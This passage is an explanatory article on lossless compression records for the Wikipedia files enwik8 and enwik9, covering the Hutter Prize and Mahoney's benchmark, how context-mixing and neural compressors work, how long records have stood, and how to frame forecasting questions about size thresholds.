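# How long text compression records last, and how to forecast when a threshold will be crossed

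## What a text compression record measures

Lossless compression turns a file into a smaller one from which a program can rebuild the original exactly. Since 2006 programmers have competed to do this to fixed excerpts of the English Wikipedia, and two public lists show the smallest sizes they have reached, with dates. The lists suit forecasting unusually well because the files never change and a size is a plain count of bytes. But the sizes are easy to confuse, because one program can have several sizes on the same file, depending on what is counted, and results from quite different contests are reported in the same unit.

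### Compression as prediction

Matt Mahoney's *Data Compression Explained* (2010) proves by counting that no program can shrink every file. There are 2ⁿ different strings of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones, so a program that shortened them all would have to give two of them the same output, and nobody could tell which one it came from. Fewer than 0.4% of strings can be shortened by even one byte (eight bits). A compressor can shorten English text only by giving short codes to likely text and long codes to gibberish.

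In text compression, a model estimates how probable each possible next symbol is, given the text so far, and a coder uses those estimates to turn the text into bits. Coding is essentially a solved problem. The best possible code uses −log₂(p) bits for a symbol to which the model gave probability p, which is one bit at p = 1/2, two bits at 1/4 and about ten at 1/1000. Contestants put most of their effort into modelling, which has no known best solution.

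Mahoney uses the digits of π to show how the choice of coder affects compressed size. If each digit has probability 0.1, the ideal average is 3.32 bits per digit. A fixed four-bit code uses 0.68 bits more than that. A Huffman code, which uses fewer bits for common symbols but must give each symbol a whole number of bits, averages 3.4. Huffman coding the digits in pairs reduces the average to 3.36, and in threes to 3.325. The excess shrinks as the coder encodes more digits together, and arithmetic coding, which nearly all the top programs use, encodes the whole file as a single unit.

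An example with invented probabilities shows how a coder turns predictions into bits. Suppose a compressor has just encoded a "t", and the next three characters are "h", "e" and a space. The model gives "h" a probability of 0.5, then "e" 0.9, then the space 0.8. The ideal code lengths are 1, 0.15 and 0.32 bits, or 1.47 bits in total for three characters that occupy 24 bits in ordinary storage. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the candidates for the next character, giving each a slice as wide as its probability. Say the slice for "h" runs from 0.1 to 0.6. The coder keeps that slice, divides it among the candidates for the character after "h", and keeps the part for "e", from 0.125 to 0.575. The space narrows the interval to 0.125 to 0.485. Its width is now 0.36, which is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, and −log₂(0.36) is again 1.47. Any number inside the final interval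 identifies all three characters, so the coder writes the shortest binary fraction in it, 0.01 (0.25 in decimal), which takes two bits. This rounding adds less than one bit and happens only once for the whole file.

The decompressor runs the same model, finds that 0.25 lies in the slice for "h", writes "h", and continues with the next letter. If the text had been "thy", the "y" alone would have taken 6.6 bits, because the model gave it a probability of only 0.01.

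The model can start with no knowledge and learn from the text it has already coded, because the decompressor has recovered the same text by that point and can repeat the learning exactly. This works whether the model consists of letter counts or a neural network. *tufazip* (Tommy He, 2026), which describes a compressor built on a neural network, points out that the loss minimised in language-model training, summed over a text and expressed in bits, is exactly the ideal compressed length of that text. Doubling the probability the model assigns to the symbol that comes next saves one bit.

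### The two files and the unit

The test data come from a dump of the English Wikipedia dated 3 March 2006. The first billion bytes make up the file enwik9, and the first 100 million make up enwik8. *About the Test Data* (Mahoney, 2006) gives checksums for verifying the files. The text is as the servers stored it, including XML tags, link markup, tables and user IDs. The tags compress easily, but the user IDs hardly compress at all.

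People quote results in bytes or in bits per character (bpc), and lower is better in both. The conversion is

bpc = 8 × compressed bytes / original bytes

where "character" really means byte, which is why some papers write "bits per byte" for the same quantity. On enwik8, 12,500,000 bytes is 1 bpc. On enwik9, the 110,793,128 bytes with which a program called fx2-cmix won an award in 2024, according to the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, is 0.886 bpc. A difference of 0.01 bpc amounts to 125,000 bytes on the small file and 1.25 million on the large one.

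Bytes are a safer unit for a forecast than bits per character (bpc). The prize page gives 1.225 bpc for its 2017 enwik8 record, but the listed size of 15,284,944 bytes works out to 1.223 bpc. This small difference matters if a threshold is set between the two figures.

A bpc figure for one file also does not apply to the other. In the 25 March 2026 table of Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, cmix v21 compresses enwik8 to 14,623,723 bytes (1.170 bpc) and enwik9 to 107,963,380 bytes (0.864 bpc). The longer file gives the model more text to learn from, so it needs fewer bits per character on average. An earlier version of cmix was under 1 bpc on enwik9 in September 2014, including the decompressor. On enwik8, no program in the March 2026 table had come within two million bytes of 1 bpc.

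Nobody knows the smallest size to which enwik9 can be compressed. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next letter of English texts and estimated that English contains between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information per character. Mahoney (2006), in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, settled on about 1, plus roughly a quarter of a bit for capitals and punctuation. Shannon's texts used only 27 symbols, the letters and the space, and contained no XML, so his range doesn't set a lower limit for enwik9. That limit is the length of the shortest program that outputs the file, and no general procedure can compute that length for an arbitrary file. Forecasters therefore have to work from the trend of the records.

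### Why the unpacking program counts

The score counts the size of the decompressor as well as the compressed file. Mahoney's reason is that a contestant could otherwise put a copy of Wikipedia in the decompressor and "compress" enwik9 to nothing. A record therefore shows that a complete description of these billion bytes exists at that length, and anyone can check it by running the decompressor.

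Counting the decompressor adds little to the total for conventional programs. The zipped decompressor of cmix v21 takes up 281,387 of 108,244,767 bytes, about a quarter of one percent. For neural networks, counting it affects the whole design. Tommy He's tufazip predicts with a Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, that has 163 million parameters (adjustable numbers). At two bytes each, they would fill 326 MB, three times the size of the compressed text. So the package contains only a small starter network, compressed to 4.33 MB, which the program expands into the full network during compression and again during decompression. The total came to 105,388,353 bytes. A larger starter predicted better and reduced the compressed text to 99.17 MB, but its stored parameters took up so much space that the package was larger than a version with no starter at all, according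 to Tom's Hardware's *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB*.

### Prize, benchmark and test loss

Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher, has funded the Hutter Prize, a cash prize for smaller totals, since August 2006. It used enwik8 until 2020 and has used enwik9 since then. The total is the size of the zipped compressor plus that of a self-extracting archive, a program that holds the compressed text and unpacks it into enwik9. Entries may use at most 10 GB of memory and 100 GB of disk, and no graphics processor. The time limit depends on the machine's speed and is about 49 hours on one core of the organisers' Intel test laptop. An entry sets a new record only if its total is at least 1% smaller than the old one. The public then has at least 30 days to comment, the organisers run the program, and Hutter makes the final decision.

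Mahoney's Large Text Compression Benchmark (LTCB) began three months before the prize and has neither prize money nor a minimum step. Under Mahoney's *Rules for the Large Text Compression Benchmark*, programs rank by the compressed size of enwik9 plus the size of a zip archive containing the decompressor and every file it needs. The benchmark does not limit time, memory or disk. Neither of the two leading programs in March 2026 could have entered for the prize, because nncp took almost three days on a graphics card and cmix took a week and 31 GB of memory.

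A program that qualifies for both lists gets a different total on each. The total for fx2-cmix is 110,351,665 bytes on the LTCB and 110,793,128 for the prize, most likely because the prize counts the compressor as well, while the LTCB counts only what is needed for unpacking. The gap is 0.4%, two fifths of the smallest improvement that wins money. It can also shift the date a threshold is crossed by more than three years. A version of nncp released in April 2021 was already below 110.5 million bytes on the LTCB, but fx2-cmix was still above that threshold by the prize's count in September 2024.

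Machine-learning papers use enwik8 differently, as a standard dataset for language models. The GluonNLP software library, for example, includes a loader for it. By convention, researchers train on the first 90 million bytes, use the next 5 million to choose settings, and report the average of −log₂(p) per character over the last 5 million. The unit is again bpc, but nobody has to produce a compressed file, the model can go over the training text any number of times, and its size doesn't count toward the score. The result measures how well a model predicts new text similar to its training text, rather than how far enwik8 can be compressed.

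### One threshold with two answers

Take the question of whether anyone has compressed enwik8 to 1 bpc, that is, to 12,500,000 bytes.

*Nacrith* (Tacconelli, February 2026) reports compressing the file to 11,737,280 bytes, or 0.9389 bpc. Unlike a test loss, this is the size of a compressed copy from which Nacrith can restore the whole text. Nacrith's predictions come mainly from SmolLM2-135M, a small language model that others had already trained on a large body of text. A simple table of recent word sequences takes over where the next piece of text is easy to guess.

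A month later, the smallest compressed enwik8 file in the LTCB table was cmix's, at 14,623,723 bytes (1.17 bits per character), so by that list the answer is no by a clear margin.

Both figures leave out the decompressor, which is a few hundred kilobytes for cmix but includes about 500 MB of model weights for Nacrith. With those weights included, Nacrith's output is around five times as large as the uncompressed file. Tacconelli argues that a user needs only one copy of the model to compress many files. That is reasonable for a working tool, but when the test is a single fixed file, the model's full size counts against that file.

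Tacconelli concedes that enwik8 was almost certainly in SmolLM2's training data, so some of Nacrith's gain may come from memorization. As a check, he compressed a British government report published a year after the model's release. Nacrith reached 0.723 bpc on it and cmix 1.148, which is fair evidence that most of the lead does not depend on having trained on the text. He also notes that Nacrith did better on the report than on *Alice in Wonderland* (0.918), which the model had surely been trained on, but this is weaker evidence because the report was easier to compress. cmix, which is not pretrained, improved even more between the two texts, from 1.635 on *Alice* to 1.148 on the report, so Nacrith's advantage over it shrank from 44% to 37%. Neither comparison shows how much of Nacrith's 0.9389 bpc result on enwik8 is due to memorization.

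Arithmetic coding comes close to the ideal compressed size only if the coder has enough precision, and part of Nacrith's result comes from that precision rather than from the language model. SmolLM2's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, and a coder that divides its interval into 65,536 units must reserve at least one unit for each token, which leaves only a quarter of the interval to reflect the model's predictions. With the same model, a finer division reduced the compressed size of the first megabyte of enwik8 from 1.817 to 1.300 bpc.

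### From a record list to a forecasting question

Forecasters often begin with a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. The cases they treat as comparable form the reference class, and the choice of class can change the estimate considerably. For example, a forecaster might want to know whether a prize-winning record will be beaten within a year. According to the award dates on the Hutter Prize page, later winners have replaced three winning entries on enwik9, two of them within a year. Adding the three replaced winners on enwik8 makes it three out of six. The forecaster has to judge whether the enwik8 records are comparable, since that file is one tenth the size and most of its records date from the 2000s.

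A record's standing time is the time until the next record on the same list. The entry before fx2-cmix is dated 2 February 2024 and fx2-cmix 3 September 2024, so the earlier record stood for 214 days. The record at the top of a list has only an open interval, which is the time it has lasted so far. Open intervals should be included because they can change the results. For example, fx2-cmix was still unbeaten on the prize list a year after its award, and including it lowers the share of enwik9 records beaten within a year from two out of three to two out of four.

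Before any calculation, the forecasting question has to specify the file, the measure, and the limits on hardware and time. The measure can be the size of the compressed file alone, the prize's total, the LTCB's total or a test loss, preferably in bytes where a file exists.

A forecasting question also has to specify whose measurements count. Prize organisers test a record on their own machines. Mahoney tests some LTCB entries himself but states that he has not verified those that others submit, and in March 2026 the measurements for both leading programs came from their own authors. A question that requires independent verification could therefore stay open long after a qualifying result appears in the table.

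A forecast question also has to say which date counts. An LTCB ranking can change within weeks. Tommy He submitted the first version of tufazip on 7 September 2026, and it ranked second. By the table's update of 19 November, the improved version was thirteenth, with cmix-neif 2.0 listed at 89.35 MB, according to Tom's Hardware. The prize record changes more slowly, but there are more dates to choose from. fx2-cmix was submitted on 11 August 2024, is dated 3 September in the prize table, and was accepted on 8 October. A question that closed at the end of that September would resolve yes by the submission date or the table date, but no by the acceptance date.

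## Hutter Prize records since 2006 and how long each stood

By 30 October 2026, eleven entries had won the Hutter Prize, four on enwik8 and seven on enwik9. Each file also had a baseline, an existing program that the first winner had to beat. In the tables below, the dates and sizes up to September 2024 come from the Hutter Prize page, and the three later rows come from the organisers' list of winners as of 30 October. The step is the reduction from the previous total size.

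Records on enwik8:

| Program | Author | Date | Total size (bytes) | Step | Standing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| paq8f (baseline) | Matt Mahoney | 24 Mar 2006 | 18,324,887 | – | 185 days |
| paq8hp5 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | 25 Sep 2006 | 17,073,018 | 6.83% | 231 days |
| paq8hp12 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | 14 May 2007 | 16,481,655 | 3.46% | 740 days |
| decomp8 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | 23 May 2009 | 15,949,688 | 3.23% | 3,087 days |
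| phda9 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | 4 Nov 2017 | 15,284,944 | 4.17% | unbeaten when the prize changed files |

Records on enwik9:

| Program | Author | Date | Total size (bytes) | Step | Standing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phda9v1.8 (baseline) | Alexander Rhatushnyak | 4 Jul 2019 | 116,673,681 | – | 697 days |
| starlit | Artemiy Margaritov | 31 May 2021 | 115,352,938 | 1.13% | 776 days |
| fast cmix | Saurabh Kumar | 16 Jul 2023 | 114,156,155 | 1.04% | 201 days |
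| fx-cmix | Kaido Orav | 2 Feb 2024 | 112,578,322 | 1.38% | 214 days |
| fx2-cmix | Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll | 3 Sep 2024 | 110,793,128 | 1.59% | 661 days |
| cmix-lex | Ibrahim Marcouch and Kaido Orav | 26 Jun 2026 | 109,671,639 | 1.01% | 23 days |
| cmix-obias | David Freelan | 19 Jul 2026 | 108,521,870 | 1.05% | 5 days |
| fx2-cmix-T | Vladimir Ivanov | 24 Jul 2026 | 100,424,672 | 7.46% | open (98 days on 30 Oct 2026) |

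The eight records broken up to September 2024 had stood for a median of 464 days and a mean of 766. Neither figure describes a typical record. Four of the eight lasted between 185 and 231 days and the other four at least 697, so none lasted close to the median. The mean is high because decomp8 alone accounts for half of the total time; without it the mean is 435 days. Three more records were broken in the summer of 2026, after 661, 23 and 5 days, which brings the median down to 231 days and the mean to 620.

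phda9 has no completed standing time on enwik8. It was still the record when the prize moved to enwik9 in February 2020, 839 days after its date, so it counts as an open interval that will never close.

The baselines have the opposite problem, because nobody could win a prize for beating them until the contest opened. Hutter launched the prize on 6 August 2006, 135 days after the date of paq8f, and the first winner beat it 50 days later. The enwik9 contest opened 232 days after its baseline's date, so the prize was on offer for 465 of the 697 days that baseline stood.

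### Steps cut to the size of the hurdle

The first two entries arrived on 16 August 2006, and both failed. Dmitry Shkarin's durilca was 1.5% smaller than the baseline but used 1,650 MB of memory, which the organisers considered unreasonable. Rudi Cilibrasi's raq8g was only 0.9% smaller, short of the required 1%. Four days later Rhatushnyak submitted the first of six programs built on the PAQ family of compressors. These compressors use context mixing, which blends the next-bit predictions of many small models, each based on a different aspect of the preceding text. He replaced his entry the next day and then about once a week, with a slightly longer wait before paq8hp5, which became the first winner.

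From paq8hp2 to paq8hp6, each entry was smaller than the one before it by almost exactly the required 1%. paq8hp2 beat the requirement by 62 bytes, paq8hp3 by 31, paq8hp4 by 42, paq8hp5 by 36, and paq8hp6, in November, by 88. Margins this small are hardly chance. Either Rhatushnyak submitted each version as soon as it reached 1%, or he held back any further improvement. In both cases the requirement determined the size of the step, and the dates show when he chose to submit.

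If the organisers had counted every 1% improvement, the list would have five records from those five weeks instead of one. Under the current Hutter Prize rules, an entry is treated as withdrawn if its own author beats it within 30 days. The notes on the 2006 list mark the earlier versions as superseded, which fits the same practice. The rule does not apply when somebody else beats the entry, so a burst of improvements leaves a single record only if one person made them all.

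The minimum improvement needed to win an award on enwik8 was probably higher than 1% for most of the contest. The organisers mentioned 1% in their notes on the entries of August 2006, yet paq8hp6 beat a standing record by more than 1% and won nothing, though its author may have replaced it before a decision. In April 2009 he submitted a version of decomp8 that was 3.003% below the record, which would make sense if the minimum had risen to 3%. A month later he replaced it with the version that won. Every award on enwik8 was for an improvement of at least 3.2%, whereas four of the seven on enwik9 were for less than 1.2%. Forecasters who pool records from the two files are mixing large, rare improvements with small ones.

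An entry that misses the hurdle also leaves the size to beat unchanged. Two people could each find an independent improvement of 0.6%, and the list would not change until someone combined them. The prize formula gives contestants little reason to split a large gain into several entries. Hutter calculated that three monthly steps of 1% would earn only €150 more than one step of 3%, with the risk that a rival sets a record between them.

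### The gap from 2009 to 2017

decomp8 stood for almost eight and a half years, more than the next four longest standing times put together. Hutter gave his explanation in 2023, in the Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, a page of questions and answers. The previous record had become harder to beat, he wrote, and so there were fewer winners.

Difficulty must be part of the reason, but it explains the timing poorly. If it were the main cause, standing times should have kept getting longer, but the records set by fast cmix in 2023 and fx-cmix in early 2024 were each broken within eight months.

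The enwik8 years differed from the later ones in several ways that probably mattered as much. Rhatushnyak won every award on that file, so the gaps between records also show how long one man took between winning entries. Rivals could not build on his programs, because the source code of the winning entries up to 2017 is not public. They had the older PAQ code, and decomp8 was 13% smaller than the 2006 PAQ baseline. A newcomer had to make up much of that difference before improving on the record.

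Contestants were also short of hardware. Hutter quotes a letter from one of the most successful, who had no access to a computer with 1 GB of memory. The best machine he had found had 512 MB and was seven or eight kilometres away, about 20 minutes by bicycle. He usually tested on a 5 MB piece of enwik8 instead. The prize money was modest too, with decomp8 earning €1,614 two years after the previous award.

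### Ten times the money

James Bowery, who runs the prize with Hutter and Mahoney, announced in *Hutter Prize Goes Big* on 21 February 2020 that the prize fund was now €500,000 and the new file was enwik9. Hutter had raised the file size, the prize fund and the limits on time, memory and disk space tenfold at the same time. An entry earns the fund multiplied by its percentage improvement, so each 1% now paid €5,000 instead of €500. The fund does not shrink when somebody wins, so later winners earn the same amount per 1%.

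Nobody won for 15 months. Hutter responded by easing the target by 5,000 bytes a day, or about 1.5% a year, from 1 January 2021. He made the change gradual so that the first person to notice it could not win at once. If he measured the required 1% improvement from the eased target, even a program no better than the baseline would have qualified by late August, so a record in 2021 was close to certain.

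Margaritov's starlit improved on the original baseline by more than 1%, so it didn't need the discount. The gain came mainly from reordering the text. A compressor that learns as it goes predicts text better when related material comes shortly before it, so Margaritov placed similar articles next to each other.

He still received the bonus. Under the formula, his improvement earned about €5,660. The discount added €21.73 a day, or €3,260 over the 150 days to 31 May, for a total of €8,920, close to the €9,000 in the prize table. Slashdot's *New Hutter Prize Winner Achieves Milestone for Lossless Compression of Human Knowledge* (2021) likewise gave the bonus as 60% of the basic award. Hutter's account gives €8,260, apparently because he added the bonus to the minimum award of €5,000. Awards since then have followed the formula without the discount, so an old record no longer becomes easier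 to beat with time.

More prize money did not bring quick records at first. One likely reason is that tests took longer. A run of paq8hp5 on enwik8 took about five hours, while starlit took about 50 on enwik9. Hutter expected contestants to do most of their testing on enwik8 or smaller files and to use enwik9 only for final adjustments, but each attempt at those adjustments still took two days.

### Winners who start from the last winner's code

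Under the rules for enwik9, a winner must publish documented source code before receiving the prize money. Kumar built fast cmix on earlier programs and mainly made them faster. Orav then replaced one of the main components of fast cmix. According to *fx-cmix*, the page for his entry, the new component tracks its position in the structure of a wiki page, for example inside a link, a table or a list. Seven months later, he and Knoll had extended fx-cmix into fx2-cmix.

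Speed matters so much because the winning programs run close to the time limit. The prize table lists about 50 hours for starlit, 43 for fast cmix and about 50 for fx-cmix. A contestant who saves time in one part of a program can use it to run larger models in another.

Orav and Knoll (2024) made such an exchange in *fx2-cmix*, removing 13 predictors and three mixers, which combine predictions, to make room for a slower and more detailed model of the text. The new model reduces words to their stems and sorts them into classes such as articles and conjunctions. It predicts from four separate histories of recent words, two of which leave out classes that carry little meaning.

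They also improved on Margaritov's idea of rearranging the articles. A language model turned each article into a list of 1,024 numbers that represent its content, and a second program reduced each list to a single number for sorting. They finished the order partly by hand. Decompression took 65 hours on a rented machine, within the 68-hour limit for a machine of that speed. Together, these changes reduced the total size by 1.59%.

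Public code lets a new contestant start from the current record, which is the most plausible reason that two records followed fast cmix within 14 months. But it does not guarantee a steady pace. In February 2024 a member of the team that verifies entries wrote in Slashdot's *New Hutter Prize Awarded for Even Smaller Data Compression Milestone* (2024) that the competition seemed to be heating up, because fx-cmix had come only six months after the previous winner. One more record followed within the year, and then there was none for 661 days.

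A record can also stand long after someone has made a smaller archive. In June 2021, less than three weeks after starlit's date, Mahoney (2021) told the prize's mailing list in *Re: HKCP Time* that the program cmix-hp had compressed enwik9 to 113,712,798 bytes. That is 1.1% smaller than starlit's archive in Mahoney's benchmark table, so a smaller archive existed for nearly all of the 776 days that starlit stood. cmix-hp never became a prize record, perhaps because it took 52 hours and 37 minutes on Mahoney's machine. Two years later, Kumar won with a program that took less time and produced an archive only 33,420 bytes larger than cmix-hp's.

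### What the dates stand for

The dates in the prize table do not all mark the same event. The date for fx-cmix, 2 February 2024, is the day of the award, which Bowery (2024) announced three days later in *Kaido Orav's fx-cmix Wins 6911€ Hutter Prize Award!* The date for fx2-cmix is the day Bowery (2024) opened the public review in *Begin 30 Day Comment Period On Kaido Orav's fx2-cmix*, five weeks before the award. The 214 days in the table therefore run from an award to the start of a review. The interval between the two awards is 249 days, about a sixth longer. The date for starlit, 31 May 2021, is also some weeks earlier than the news of its award, which Slashdot carried in July.

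A difference of a month matters little when records stand for two years, but it mattered in the summer of 2026, when records stood for less than a month.

### The prize in the autumn of 2026

On 27 June 2026 the Hutter Prize page still listed fx2-cmix as the record and invited entries below 109,685,197 bytes. The organisers later recognised cmix-lex, which beat that target by 13,558 bytes, and dated it 26 June. Anyone checking the page to settle a question about that week would therefore have found a different answer on the 27th than in the autumn.

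Freelan's cmix-obias came 23 days after cmix-lex, and Ivanov's fx2-cmix-T came five days later. Because each review lasts at least 30 days, the organisers must have been reviewing more than one of these entries at once. All three were on the list of winners by 30 October, with awards of €5,050, €5,240 and €37,300. These awards match the prize formula to within about €11, and their total exceeds the €37,895 awarded to the eight earlier winning entries.

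cmix-obias shows how quickly a contestant can now build on a rival's entry. According to its page, *cmix-obias*, the program is a fork of cmix-lex that runs 76% faster thanks to 15 separate optimisations. The time saved went into a larger neural component for predicting the next byte. A second small network, trained in advance, corrects the predictions, and its stored parameters take up only 23,002 bytes of the total.

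fx2-cmix-T is a different kind of event. Its step of 7.46% is the largest on either file and more than the whole reduction from the 2019 baseline to fx2-cmix, which was 5.0% in just over five years. That earlier pace had matched Hutter's expectation of at most 1% a year for the next 20 years or so, although he added that somebody might make a breakthrough of 20% at any time.

Four of six winning enwik9 entries have now lost the record within a year, not counting fx2-cmix-T, which is too recent. Before the new records, the count was two of four, including fx2-cmix. The two additions are cmix-lex and cmix-obias, which held the record for a combined four weeks.

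More entries are also coming in. *Semi-automated Judging Assistant* (Bowery, 18 August 2026) describes a tool that rebuilds a submitted program, runs it within the resource limits and checks the output. Eight days later Bowery said the tool was meant partly to cope with a 30-fold increase in the rate of entries, but he did not say which periods he was comparing. The tool was in alpha testing and optional, though he said entries prepared for it might get a decision sooner. If judging becomes the bottleneck, the time between submission and award will depend partly on the queue. The prize page lists failed and superseded entries for enwik8 but only winners for enwik9, so it does not show how many of the new entries the organisers have rejected or not yet judged.

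The smallest result on the LTCB in November, 89.35 MB by cmix-neif 2.0, was not among the prize winners on 30 October. The program may not have been entered for the prize, and it might not qualify. The time limit is 70,000 hours divided by the machine's score on Geekbench 5, a standard speed test. On the organisers' laptop, that allows 49 hours for a program that uses one core and 15 for one that uses four. Tom's Hardware reports that cmix-neif takes about 49 hours on four cores of a server processor, which is far too long if it keeps all four busy but may be acceptable if it uses only one. If it won, it would lower the prize record by about 11%.

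After fx2-cmix-T, the next winner needs a total of at most 99,420,425 bytes. Unless the rules change, the next record on the prize list will therefore be the first below 100 million bytes.

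## Records without hardware limits and the effect of new architectures

The LTCB requires no minimum improvement and sets no limits on hardware or time. Its history of first-place entries therefore shows more directly than the prize list what each technique added and how long new kinds of neural network took to reach the top.

### First places since 2009

Mahoney's table ranks one version of each program, but his notes give dates and totals for earlier versions. In order of date, the programs that took first place on enwik9 were these:

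| Program | Date | Total size (bytes) | Step | Standing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| durilca'kingsize | Jul–Nov 2009 | 127,784,888 | – | about 4.5 years or more |
| cmix v2 | 29 May 2014 | 126,633,724 | 0.90% | 29 days |
| cmix v3 | 27 Jun 2014 | 126,246,552 | 0.31% | 25 days |
| cmix v4 | 22 Jul 2014 | 125,899,995 | 0.27% | 22 days |
| cmix v5 | 13 Aug 2014 | 125,690,180 | 0.17% | 21 days |
| cmix v6 | 3 Sep 2014 | 124,334,519 | 1.08% | 433 days |
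| cmix v8 | 10 Nov 2015 | 124,095,055 | 0.19% | 150 days |
| cmix v9 | 8 Apr 2016 | 124,036,309 | 0.05% | 70 days |
| cmix v10 | 17 Jun 2016 | 123,421,419 | 0.50% | 16 days |
| cmix v11 | 3 Jul 2016 | 123,150,215 | 0.22% | 127 days |
| cmix v12 | 7 Nov 2016 | 121,894,377 | 1.02% | 168 days |
| cmix v13 | 24 Apr 2017 | 120,658,664 | 1.01% | 212 days |
| cmix v14 | 22 Nov 2017 | 119,221,209 | 1.19% | 178 days |
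| cmix v15 | 19 May 2018 | 118,176,846 | 0.88% | 140 days |
| cmix v16 | 6 Oct 2018 | 117,138,156 | 0.88% | 169 days |
| cmix v17 | 24 Mar 2019 | 116,602,534 | 0.46% | 102 days |
| phda9 1.8 | 4 Jul 2019 | 116,587,793 | 0.01% | 29 days |
| cmix v18 | 2 Aug 2019 | 115,923,328 | 0.57% | 520 days |
| nncp v2 | 3 Jan 2021 | 114,416,926 | 1.30% | 34 days |
| nncp v2.1 | 6 Feb 2021 | 112,319,355 | 1.83% | 77 days |
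| nncp v3 | 24 Apr 2021 | 110,231,784 | 1.86% | 38 days |
| nncp v3.1 | 1 Jun 2021 | 108,579,652 | 1.50% | 874 days |
| nncp v3.2 | 23 Oct 2023 | 107,261,318 | 1.21% | 884 to 1,050 days |

The total for nncp v2 includes a 99,671-byte decompressor that Mahoney's printed sum omits. cmix v7, from February 2015, is missing because it did not set a record. Its compressed text was 4,148 bytes smaller than v6's, but its decompressor was 4,877 bytes larger.

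Two parts of the list are uncertain. durilca'kingsize joined the benchmark in July 2009 and received a new dictionary in November. It probably led until cmix v2 overtook it, since cmix v1's total was 1.1 million bytes larger. Earlier versions of phda9 arrived between January 2018 and February 2019, and some of them may have led between two versions of cmix. The dates are accurate to about a day. *CMIX*, the program's own page, dates v18 and v20 one day earlier than Mahoney does.

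The 21 records from cmix v2 to nncp v3.1 stood for a median of 102 days and a mean of 164 days. The median on the prize list is 231 days. The difference comes largely from authors who updated their own programs whenever they had a small gain to publish. Authors who already held first place set 18 of the 22 records from cmix v2 to nncp v3.2.

New leaders are much rarer than new records. Byron Knoll's cmix led for five years, lost first place to Alexander Rhatushnyak's phda9 by 14,741 bytes in July 2019, and took it back within a month. Fabrice Bellard's nncp overtook it in January 2021 and led for more than five years. Forecasts of the next record and of the next program to lead therefore need different base rates, even though both questions would resolve from the same table.

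Reaching the top places also came to require much more time and memory. durilca'kingsize compressed enwik9 in 23 minutes using 13 GB of memory, while Knoll's cmix v2 took almost a week and used 28 GB. The machines differed, but cmix v2 ran for about 400 times as long to produce a total 0.9% smaller.

### Blending many small models

durilca predicts by partial matching, a method from 1984. As He explains, such a program counts which characters have followed the most recent stretch of text before, and falls back on a shorter stretch when the longer one is new. After "the Unite", for example, it would look up what came next on earlier occasions. The method is fast, but at each point it relies mostly on one length of context.

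PAQ and its descendants, including cmix, use many models at once, each of which estimates the probability that the next bit is a 1. One model might base its estimate on the last three letters, another on the current word and the one before it, and a third on the cell above in a table. A mixer then combines the estimates, and much of PAQ's success comes from how it combines them.

Averaging the probabilities would be a poor method. Suppose one model has recognised a phrase and gives the next bit a probability of 0.99, while another has no information and gives 0.5. The average is 0.745, and if the bit is indeed a 1, coding it costs 0.42 bits. At 0.99 it would have cost 0.014. PAQ's mixer avoids this loss by working with the logarithm of the odds:

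s = w₁ · ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) + w₂ · ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂)) + …

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the models' estimates, the w's are weights, and p is the blended probability that goes to the coder. A model with no information now has no effect, because the logarithm of even odds is zero.

After each bit the mixer adjusts its weights. It adds to each one

learning rate × (bit − p) × ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

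which is the direction that would have made the code for that bit shorter. An invented case shows the size of these adjustments. Two models estimate 0.9 and 0.6, their weights are 0.7 and 0.4, and the blend comes out at 0.85. If the bit is a 1 and the learning rate is 0.02, the first weight rises by 0.007 and the second by 0.001. If the bit is a 0, the first falls by 0.037. A model that was confident and wrong loses influence quickly.

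The best weights differ between tables and sentences, so PAQ-style programs keep several sets of weights and choose among them by context. *fx-cmix* also changes the contexts its models use when the text switches from prose to a list or table, and turns some predictors on or off depending on the last character, link or bracket.

Knoll built the first cmix from PAQ code, adding more models and more layers of mixers. In version 11 he added partial matching, the method behind the rival program durilca, as another model, and the record size fell by 0.2%.

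### Preparing the text

Some of the gains came from transforming the file before prediction. cmix first replaces common words with short codes from a dictionary. This shortens the file, so a model whose context is a fixed number of bytes can use more of the preceding text. The dictionary has to be included with the decompressor, so Knoll compressed it with cmix itself, from 465,211 bytes to about 90,000.

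Reordering the encyclopedia's articles reduced the compressed size more than most changes to the models did. The technique came from Artemiy Margaritov's prize entry starlit, and Knoll adopted it in cmix v19 in August 2021, along with changes from his own prize entry, cmix-hp. Mahoney's figures allow a rough test of where the gain came from. Between v18 and v19, the compressed size of enwik9 fell by 4.2 million bytes, while that of the smaller enwik8 fell by 345 bytes. General improvements to the models should have noticeably reduced both, so nearly all the gain must have come from changes that help only on the larger file, most likely the new article order.

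This 3.6% improvement was the largest between any two versions of cmix, but it does not appear in the table of first places because nncp was already three million bytes ahead.

### Networks that learn while they compress

An LSTM is a neural network that reads text one symbol at a time and carries a memory forward as it reads. lstm-compress, which uses only an LSTM to make predictions, compressed enwik9 to 174.0 million bytes, a worse result than that of dozens of conventional programs. Yet when Knoll added an LSTM to cmix v12 in November 2016, the record fell by 1.0%. A weak model can still improve a blend if it is right where the other models are wrong. Adding the LSTM also increased compression time from 4.4 days to 6.6.

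Combining the two kinds of model takes one extra calculation, because a network of this sort usually predicts a whole byte while the mixer works on single bits. Say the network gives "e" a probability of 0.6 and "a" 0.3. In the standard computer code for letters, these two share their first five bits, and the sixth is 1 for "e" and 0 for "a". To find the probability that the next bit is 1, the program adds up the probabilities of all bytes that match the bits already known and have a 1 in the next position, then divides by the total for all bytes still possible. If only "e" and "a" remain when the sixth bit comes up, the estimate is 0.6 / 0.9, or 0.67. The program feeds this estimate to the mixer like any other, and it can do the same with a Transformer's predictions.

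Bellard, by contrast, left out the hand-built models. *NNCP*, his program's web page, describes it as an experiment in building a practical compressor from neural networks. The program first converts the text into symbols from a dictionary of about 16,000 entries. The network starts with weights that the decompressor can reproduce, predicts the next symbols, and passes its probabilities to the coder. It then adjusts its weights so that they would have given those symbols higher probabilities, and moves on to the next stretch of text.

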